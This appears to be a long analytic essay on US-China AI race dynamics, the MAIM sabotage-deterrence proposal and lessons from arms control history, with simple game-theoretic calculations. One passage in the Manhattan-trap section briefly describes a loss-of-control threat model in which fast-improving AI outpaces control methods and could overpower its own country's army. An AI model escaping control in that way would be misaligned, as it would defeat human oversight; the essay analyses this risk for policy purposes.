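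Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would move them down the table. They cite polls, the international AI summits of 2023 and 2024, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the perceived harm can fall as well as rise.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence hold beliefs that make racing a mistake. To justify a race, a government must think that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a rival with nuclear weapons. It must also think that other governments know this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman assume both beliefs for the sake of argument and don't defend them.

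One consequence is a danger of war. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would see the American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk:

- The rival has not noticed how important superintelligence is. In that case it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
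- The United States hides the project, which would be very hard with something so large.
- The rival thinks it can win. The race is then close, and neither side has time to spare for safety.

Espionage creates a similar problem. If the rival's spies can get into the project, the American lead will disappear, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack.

Racing also increases the danger of losing control of AI. A lead can be decisive only if the leader's AI improves so quickly that nobody else can catch up or interfere, and methods of controlling AI are least likely to keep up when it improves that fast. A system able to defeat any foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Even if the system stayed obedient, the few people who controlled it could use it to overpower Congress and the courts, ending the democracy that the race was meant to defend.

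Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it should get 2 and the other 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table reverses these last two numbers, which would make restraint best in every case and contradict their text.) With these values, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. An inspection system could therefore be far from perfect and still give a state enough confidence to hold back.

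The gap between 10 and 2 is an assumption, though, and another of their examples shows how much such assumptions matter. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of human extinction, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, with results as bad for America as extinction. A government that cares only about national survival would then build it, but would hold back if it put China's chance at 5%.

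Their argument also depends on superintelligence being a separate project that a government decides to start, and they expect outsiders to be able to tell it apart from civilian AI. This looks doubtful in 2026, because the companies closest to AGI also sell AI to the public and train their next models in the same kind of data centres. A country could reach superintelligence through ordinary business competition without its government choosing to race.

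### The reply that slowing down hands victory to a rival

People who oppose a pause often say that the other side would win. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes one version of this argument, that the winner takes all and "there is no pause button". Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned in 2025 that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

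This reply is a good argument against stopping alone, at least for a state without a clear lead. Even in a stag hunt, a state should hurry if it is sure that its rival will. But Katzke and Futerman propose that both states hold back, and the reply counts against their proposal only if China would refuse or would cheat undetected.

Aschenbrenner, who predicted a government AGI project, has a more careful version in which the United States races hard so that it can later spend part of its lead on safety, for example by taking extra months to work on alignment. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a larger lead does allow more safety, but enmity reduces it, and an all-out race would probably increase enmity. If racing harder doubled both the lead, from 0.1 to 0.2, and enmity, from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.25.

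Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not start a war while it was falling behind, and that the United States could afterwards persuade or force it to accept American safety rules. The plan also assumes that American leaders would use the lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt this of the Trump administration, which has promised global dominance in AI and shown little concern about alignment.

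The lead may also be worth less than racers suppose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage, partly because spies could soon pass what the winner had learned to its rivals. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If these sceptics are right, a country loses much less by coming second and so has less reason to hurry.

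Racing would also harm safety in ways that the models leave out. It leaves less time, money and staff for alignment research. It encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to share safety methods and for the public to learn of the risks. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious of them may decide for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford a frontier model today, so there are far fewer serious racers.

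AI also makes military strength harder to judge. Missiles can be counted by satellite, but nobody can measure a model's abilities that way, and even its developers often misjudge them. Two governments might each believe they would win a war, or one might strike early in a crisis because it feared losing its nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues think such fears could be dangerous even if unfounded.

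### Races against rivals who were not racing

Twice in the twentieth century, American scientists and officials hurried to build weapons because they wrongly believed a dictatorship was about to get them first.

In August 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered fission, so the fear was reasonable, and many scientists on the Manhattan Project shared it. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a large bomb programme. It expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and it needed the materials and workers elsewhere.

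The American project had barely started to grow by then. Late in 1944, Allied investigators learned from German papers that there was no German bomb to fear, but the project that this fear had started continued anyway. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left once he learned this, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The project had acquired other purposes, including the war with Japan, and its own momentum.

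The second case began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month after Sputnik, a secret US government study, the Gaither Report, warned that the United States was falling behind. US intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of these missiles by the early 1960s, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

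Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, worked 70-hour weeks on the problem and stayed out of the pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect from it. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about 40. Khrushchev had been bluffing, and had not used the years when a crash programme might have given him a real advantage.

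American officials had made a similar mistake about bombers a few years earlier. They expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers and built more than 2,500 of their own, while the Soviet Union produced 93 of the type they feared most. Because of these errors, the United States probably got the atomic bomb and a large missile force years earlier than it otherwise would have, and the Soviet Union later built up its own forces in response.

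Officials can also underestimate a real rival. Many American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years, until 1949. These cases show that fear of a rival is sometimes justified, and that very able people with access to secret information can be wrong for years about whether they are in a race. Finding out early is therefore very valuable.

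### Whether China is racing to AGI

Evidence about China's aims could determine whether the United States races if the two countries are in a stag hunt. It would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, because the United States would race even if it knew that China was holding back.

Rendall and colleagues think it far from clear that the United States and China are racing. In public, at least, China doesn't obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Neither country has applied to its AI work the secrecy and controls typical of the nuclear arms race. They quote AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States "almost entirely" created the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if politicians think that regulation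 would help China.

The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, and it allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the equipment.

Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. Some Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which is consistent with this, since a state seeking a decisive advantage would probably not let them give their best work to Americans. But publishing also makes sense for a country that is behind, because it wins users and weakens the leader's business, so a Chinese company that took the lead might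 stop publishing.

Some evidence points the other way. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. But this is one company's plan, and the sum is small beside the several hundred billion dollars that four American companies spend in a year. China could also expand quickly if it chose to. Chessen and Martell note that it planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding five times as much electricity generation a year as the United States. That is only evidence of what China could do, and American analysts came to believe in a missile gap partly because they assumed the Soviet Union would build as many missiles as it could.

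The case that China isn't racing rests mostly on its public statements and visible behaviour, neither of which would reveal a secret programme. It is still stronger than the case that China is racing, which relies on company announcements and on what American officials would do in Beijing's place. The case that China is racing would become stronger if several leading Chinese companies stopped publishing weights at once, if Beijing made them pool their chips, or if well-known researchers disappeared from public view. Each could have an innocent explanation, but all three together would be hard to explain without a state project.

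China's aims may also change in response to American ones. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and a commission that advises Congress has called for a new Manhattan Project. A Chinese official who took these statements at face value would have good reason to recommend a crash programme. Rendall and colleagues warn that describing AI development as a race could push China into one even if it isn't racing now. If that happened, American officials would probably see the Chinese programme as proof that they were right to hurry.

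## Threats of sabotage as a substitute for agreement

Katzke and Futerman treated an attack on a country's data centres as one of the dangers of racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the same danger could discourage countries from racing at all. They reason that if every state expects its rivals to disable any AI project that might let it dominate them, no state will attempt one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war and survive it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

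TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes a scenario in which Beijing has overtaken the American companies and is close to having AI that improves itself. Washington might then threaten sabotage, because it could soon be unable to catch up. The threats would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to military strikes, and finally to hostilities that go beyond AI. Beijing would have a chance to back down before each further step.

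The proposal is partly a forecast and partly advice. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to behave this way by default, because states have the motive and the means. They also want governments to make the arrangement steadier by discussing which projects they would find intolerable, opening data centres to inspection, and not protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals panic.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

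A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | An attack, usually visible within minutes | An estimate of how far a rival's research has got |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Each side's cities | Each side's AI projects |
| What happens if a state waits to be sure | It can still retaliate | It may be too late |
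| Whether the victim must know who acted | Yes | Not necessarily |

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable trigger and weapons that survive a first strike. They conclude that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these are standards for retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on acting first, and a state that acts first does not need weapons that survive an attack. They also want MAIM to last only some years, until states can build something more stable.

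"Superintelligence Strategy" also says that MAIM can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that early, limited sabotage shows a rival it has crossed a line. A government that can't tell whether a foreign power or a software fault caused its project to fail learns nothing about where the line is, and it might blame the wrong country.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. But unlike the United States, China and Russia, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

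### Seeing a dangerous project

MAIM works only if rivals can see a dangerous project, tell when it crosses a line, and disable it for long enough to matter. Their threat to do so must also be believable without starting a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja think large projects are hard to hide because of their size and because most AI companies guard their secrets poorly. But seeing a building reveals little about the AI inside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence, adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a model can improve considerably after its main training in ways its developers can't fully foresee, so even a spy who could read the developers' messages would mostly find guesses about what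 the model will be able to do.

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without people. They call this an "intelligence recursion". The choice is sensible because a small lead could become decisive at that point.

Developers can approach the line gradually, though, by letting AI do a little more of the research each month, so that no single month's change would seem to justify an attack. MIRI also notes that a model trained to write ordinary software will usually be better at AI research too, so a company could come very close to the line without intending to.

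Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested this by taking down the power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, even if they didn't know how much damage would trigger a response. With AI research, a government may not know whether the forbidden event has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja also answer that governments can clarify the line through continuing talks, which is more convincing, provided the talks start well before a crisis.

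### When both sides are wrong by six months

Suppose a state's estimate of its rival's progress can be wrong by up to six months either way, and disabling a project takes one month. Let T be the number of months between the start of fully automated research and superintelligence.

To be sure of never attacking a project that has not crossed the line, the state must wait until its estimate puts the crossing at least six months in the past. To be sure of never acting too late, it must start no more than T − 7 months after the estimated crossing, allowing six months for error and one for the work. It can do both only if

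T ≥ 6 + 7 = 13 months.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put T at months to years. Critics, including David Abecassis, think it might be days or weeks. If T is four months, a state determined never to act too late has to act when it thinks its rival is still three months short of the line.

Suppose two states are equally advanced, both follow this rule, and each overestimates the other's progress by six months. When both are nine months short of the line, each believes its rival is three months short of it and well ahead, so both attack. Each knows its own project had not crossed the line, so each regards the other's attack as unprovoked.

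If each side instead thinks the other is six months further behind than it really is, both feel safely ahead. Neither acts until both have been running fully automated research for three months, when one month is left to stop it.

If better information cut the possible error to one month, a T of three months would be long enough to avoid both mistakes. That is a strong reason to want inspections, whatever one thinks of sabotage.

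Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, and two colleagues warned that uncertainty of this kind could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and Mazarr repeats the warning in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but a government that has publicly promised to act would find it harder to wait for better evidence.

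### Disabling a project for long enough

Sabotage may only slow a project down. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant that probably affected only 11% of the vulnerable centrifuges. In war games about AI that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but this never stopped development. The games are weak evidence because there were only a few and their outcomes depend on what the organisers assume about sabotage.

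Even effective sabotage might not deter. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argued that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try. A simple calculation shows when this is true. Suppose success is worth V to the state and giving up is worth 0. If it continues, there is a probability p that sabotage stops the project, in which case the state also suffers an extra loss K, such as wasted money or damage to other industries. Continuing is worth

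(1 − p)V − pK,

so the threat deters only if K is greater than V(1 − p)/p. If sabotage works nine times in ten, the extra loss has to exceed only a ninth of the value of success. If it works half the time, the loss must exceed the full value of success, and if it works one time in five, four times that value.

MAIM's supporters think superintelligence could bring something close to world domination, which makes V enormous. That belief gives rivals a reason to threaten sabotage, but it also gives the leader a reason to defy the threat. MIRI concludes that threatening only the project would probably be too weak, and that states would have to threaten broader punishment, which carries a much higher risk of war.

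Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend money and time protecting its project, and might choose less alarming research methods to avoid the worst threats. This is plausible, but it would only slow a race, whereas MAIM was originally meant to deter anyone from starting one.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

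In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney infer from this that China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. They point out that governments now regard training a model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change once officials understand superintelligence, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard a state that bids for total power as the aggressor, and stopping it as self-defence.

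Better protection for AI projects could make threats of sabotage more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Some supporters of MAIM would therefore deliberately leave projects partly exposed, but the same weaknesses would help thieves.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, tries to put numbers on the forecast, assuming that the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone gets superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down:

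0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

Delaney's figures also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sabotages the project and the United States refuses to back down. This outcome carries much of the danger of war and is not much less likely than success. The inputs are one analyst's judgement, and lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the chance of success from 25% to 15%. The calculation also leaves out the best outcome for MAIM, in which the threat works without being carried out, although Delaney recognises that the United States might hold back in advance.

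Mazarr doubts that any single moment would make an attack seem necessary, because he expects superintelligence to come in many small steps and at different times in different fields. He reports that most Chinese experts also see the contest as gradual. If he is right, MAIM would add a danger of war without removing a comparable one. His objection that nobody could tell when to attack would still apply if progress were sudden.

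### A few data centres or many sites

MAIM is best suited to a state programme in a few known data centres, because rivals can watch it and know which government to hold responsible. Suppose such a programme has three months of computing left, spread evenly over five sites. To delay it by six months, rivals would have to make the remaining work take nine months instead of three, so they would need to keep two-thirds of the computing power out of action. They would have to disable four of the five sites, or 200 sites if the programme were spread over 300. Mazarr and his colleagues argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

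The example assumes that the state cannot replace the lost computers or borrow others. A government that could take over company data centres would recover sooner, so its rival would have a reason to threaten those centres too. They may also serve banks and hospitals, so an attack on them would look like an attack on the whole economy. For governments that prefer MAIM to an American race, Delaney suggests building data centres far from critical civilian and military infrastructure, where sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

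Spreading a project out slows it, as the volunteer training runs showed, but a state linking a few dozen of its own large sites would probably lose much less speed than hobbyists do. Research is even easier to disperse than training. Threats between governments would also do little to stop home-made projects. To address those, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on a separate part of their strategy, which is to keep advanced chips and dangerous capabilities from spreading.

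Some RAND analysts recommend dispersal for the opposite purpose, to make sabotage pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI work, while each hides, disperses and protects its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want AI industries that can survive an attack and defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, but they do not try to slow progress towards AGI. These plans would probably make a war over data centres less likely, but hidden and dispersed projects would be harder to inspect if governments later wanted to slow AI development.

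### Whether threats could support a treaty

Hendrycks and Khoja describe threats as a path towards agreement. They argue that wary governments would not accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations, and that few would build an inspection system without strong pressure. MIRI considers this argument circular. A state can't threaten to act when a rival crosses a line unless it can detect the crossing, but it would need that threat to obtain the inspections that make detection possible. Threatening the rival's other industries might secure inspections, but the rival would regard that as blackmail.

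MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders can see these more easily than they can judge a model's abilities, and would have more time to respond. But countries would also have to give up or delay many useful kinds of AI. The idea resembles a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it.

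A threat of this kind could support a treaty by deterring violations. In the calculation above, inspections would raise p, because members would discover a violation earlier. Agreed penalties such as trade sanctions would raise K without a missile strike. A treaty would also make an attack by mistake less likely, because members would rely on an agreed limit and evidence they could all examine instead of one government's secret estimate.

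But a government that opens its data centres to inspectors also shows its rivals what to attack. It would probably agree to inspections only if the others promised to leave those sites alone while it complied. One treaty could therefore combine Mazarr's promise not to attack with MIRI's earlier line, keeping sabotage as a last resort against a proven violator. Against a nuclear power, even then, sabotage could start the war it was meant to prevent, so the treaty would have to rely mainly on early detection and milder penalties.

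## What past arms control shows about restraint

Governments have often refused to let inspectors see what an enemy might attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main reason rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both would save money. Inspections must prove that a country is keeping its promise without revealing so much that its rival would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces, and for some weapons no level of inspection can do this.

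### The least and the most that inspectors can see

A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how this happens. Suppose a country gains 6 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 4 if its rival catches it. If the rival catches it with probability p, cheating is worth

6(1 − p) − 4p = 6 − 10p,

so the country will comply only if p is at least 60%.

The agreement is worth 4 to the rival. The rival could instead attack, using what its inspectors have learned. If p is the chance that inspections catch cheating, an attack is worth 5p, because more thorough inspections reveal more. The rival will keep the agreement only if 5p is no more than 4, so p can't exceed 80%. Any inspection system that catches cheating between 60% and 80% of the time will therefore satisfy both countries.

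The table compares this case with two others. At a military base full of other secrets, the information might be worth 10p to an attacker. In the last row, the country also gains only 2 from cheating.

| What inspectors must visit | Least that deters cheating | Most that is safe | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factory with few other secrets | 60% | 80% | Yes |
| A military base | 60% | 40% | No |
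| A military base, with less to gain from cheating | 33% | 40% | Yes |

A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less checking than a complete ban, because a few extra bombs change little once a country has a hundred. Two countries can also do without inspectors if they can catch enough cheating with spies and satellites.

The gap between the two limits is narrowest, or absent, when a weapon is small, quick to make and similar to civilian goods, because inspectors then have to visit more places and look more closely. The gap also shrinks when the army owns the sites or the country keeps most of its affairs secret.

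Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. In one of them, after the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to check that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that had hidden the weapons programmes and also handled his personal security. He had good reason to fear that inspections endangered him, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters.

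American officials took Saddam's obstruction of inspections as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think that inspections that posed no threat to Saddam would have prevented the war. They may be too confident, because some American officials had other reasons for wanting him gone.

### Battleships and bombers

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited their battleships and other capital ships. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty provided for no inspections, but a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. Spies could miss a slightly overweight ship, but that mattered little.

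The limits on capital ships lasted until the mid-1930s, when Japan withdrew. But the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so navies competed to build those instead, and the governments had to negotiate again in 1927 and 1930.

The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. Factories that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers, so only intrusive inspections would have convinced governments that others were complying. The Allies had inspected Germany in this way after the First World War, and even the French admitted that it worked. Britain would not accept such inspections because they would have shown how few military supplies it had left, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

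Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, so that inspectors would not have had to tell military ones from civilian ones. Such a ban would have been easy to check, but no government would have given up its lorries to get it. MIRI's proposal to limit advanced chips, whatever their use, would similarly make checking easier by restricting civilian uses too.

### Two attempts to control atomic energy

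The Baruch Plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in 1946, was the first formal American proposal for international control of atomic energy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), it would have created an International Atomic Development Authority to own and control every dangerous facility, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. Any national enrichment plant would have been a violation, so inspectors would not have had to determine its purpose.

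The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which would have required it to open its territory to an international authority and accept punishments it could not veto, while the United States kept its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union was also building its own bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years 1944 to 1951, finds that radical plans like this one can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence. The longer extract in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) adds that such support can be "tenuous and cynical". For instance, a government may endorse a plan because it expects its rival to refuse and take the blame.

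The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires much less. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to work towards disarmament, while the other members promised not to acquire any and got help with civilian nuclear power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare each country's records with their own measurements of its uranium and plutonium, and use seals and cameras between visits.

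Inspection works best at sites that a government has declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT when it hid much of its nuclear programme in the 1980s. The IAEA later gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them, but military bases remain difficult to inspect. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but, on Coe and Vaynman's reading, left out the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might have refused any deal that covered the bases, since visits to them could have helped the United States choose targets.

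In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, and they had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty explains only part of this limited spread, because American promises to defend allies also gave many countries less reason to build a bomb.

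The NPT is in trouble. In May 2026 its members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran objected to it and to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. Many governments wanted the document to mention the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its obligations. Other governments have now seen that accepting inspectors does not protect a site from bombing, which will make it harder to persuade them to open their data centres to inspectors.

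### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspections. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions from the final text.

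A few months before signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a plan to greatly expand its programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 sites under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven of the sites were reserve factories, which together could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

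In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from a military microbiology site. Livestock had died farther along the same line, and the wind had blown from the north shortly before the outbreak. The study concluded that anthrax had escaped from the site into the air. American agencies had long suspected this, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave the United States no right to visit the site. It could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

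The head of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times in little over a year to end it. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 and promised inspections, but Russian negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996.

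American and European aid later opened Biopreparat's sites to outsiders, but the three main military laboratories were still closed to them in 2014. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this difference, since military sites contain more secrets. The laboratories might also have stayed closed because they were still breaking the convention, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but until mid-1971 the United States used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that it continued in secret. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, concluded that this deception did not influence the Soviet decision about its own programme. Even so, the Soviet government had no inspectors who could have shown that the American programme had ended.

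### Missiles at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but these missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States therefore proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into their most secret factories.

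The two governments solved this by making the inspections narrower. Each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. At Votkinsk, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides thought the risk of undetected cheating was small enough to accept. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American by NATO's count.

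The treaty allowed inspections only until 2001. From 2013 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia has always denied this, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

The six-year delay supports a complaint by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, that officials in Washington avoid serious action against violators to protect the negotiating process. In the earlier calculation, if a slow response reduces the cheater's loss from 4 to 2, inspectors must catch cheating at least 75% of the time instead of 60%. A government that hesitates to punish violations therefore needs more intrusive inspections, which are harder to negotiate.

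### A restraint among scientists

Civilian researchers have also held back from work they could do. Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that descendants can inherit. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. Many countries prohibited it, and most researchers who had the skills did not pursue it.

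In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. His team was small and used CRISPR, a cheap method available in thousands of laboratories. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, but none stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later tightened its laws.

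One scientist broke the restraint on editing babies, but his colleagues condemned him instead of rushing to catch up. Armies had no interest in edited babies, and a laboratory that waited lost little. The harm was limited to a few children and their possible descendants, whereas a similar breach with a dangerous AI system could affect everyone before a court had time to act.

### Conditions that favoured restraint

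Four conditions seem to have helped past arms control: few producers, visible facilities, doubts about the military benefit, and fear shared by both sides. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Case | Few producers | Visible facilities | Doubtful military benefit | Shared fear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Never adopted |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Held until the mid-1930s |
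| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | Partly | Partly | Massive Soviet violation |
| NPT | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Mostly held |
| INF Treaty | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Held for over 20 years |
| Heritable gene editing | No | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly held, with one famous breach |

Biological weapons and gene editing were equally hard to monitor. The main difference was that the Soviet leadership expected a military advantage from biological weapons, whereas a rogue scientist could expect little except fame from gene editing. The Baruch Plan failed even though only the United States had the bomb, because the United States did not want to give it up first and the Soviet Union did not want to be without one.

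Six cases cannot show how much each condition matters, and other explanations are possible. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that Washington and Moscow also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. If he is right, the United States and China might find an AI agreement attractive partly because it would keep other countries behind, which would make those countries less willing to join. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) puts the question of whether rivals want to negotiate at all ahead of the technical problems of enforcement.

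### How AI compares

| Condition | State programmes | Companies | Home-made projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Good: few governments could afford one | Mixed: a handful lead, but others follow within months | Poor: anyone with a gaming computer |
| Visible facilities | Mixed: large sites are visible, but the work is secret | Fairly good: most large data centres are publicly known | Poor: nothing to see |
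| Doubtful military benefit | Poor: officials expect a great advantage | Poor: armies buy the same models, and so do paying customers | Fairly good: little use against an army, though useful to criminals |
| Shared fear | Mixed: governments fear accidents, but also fear losing | Mixed: some have paused training, but all have competitors | Poor: nobody can speak for them |

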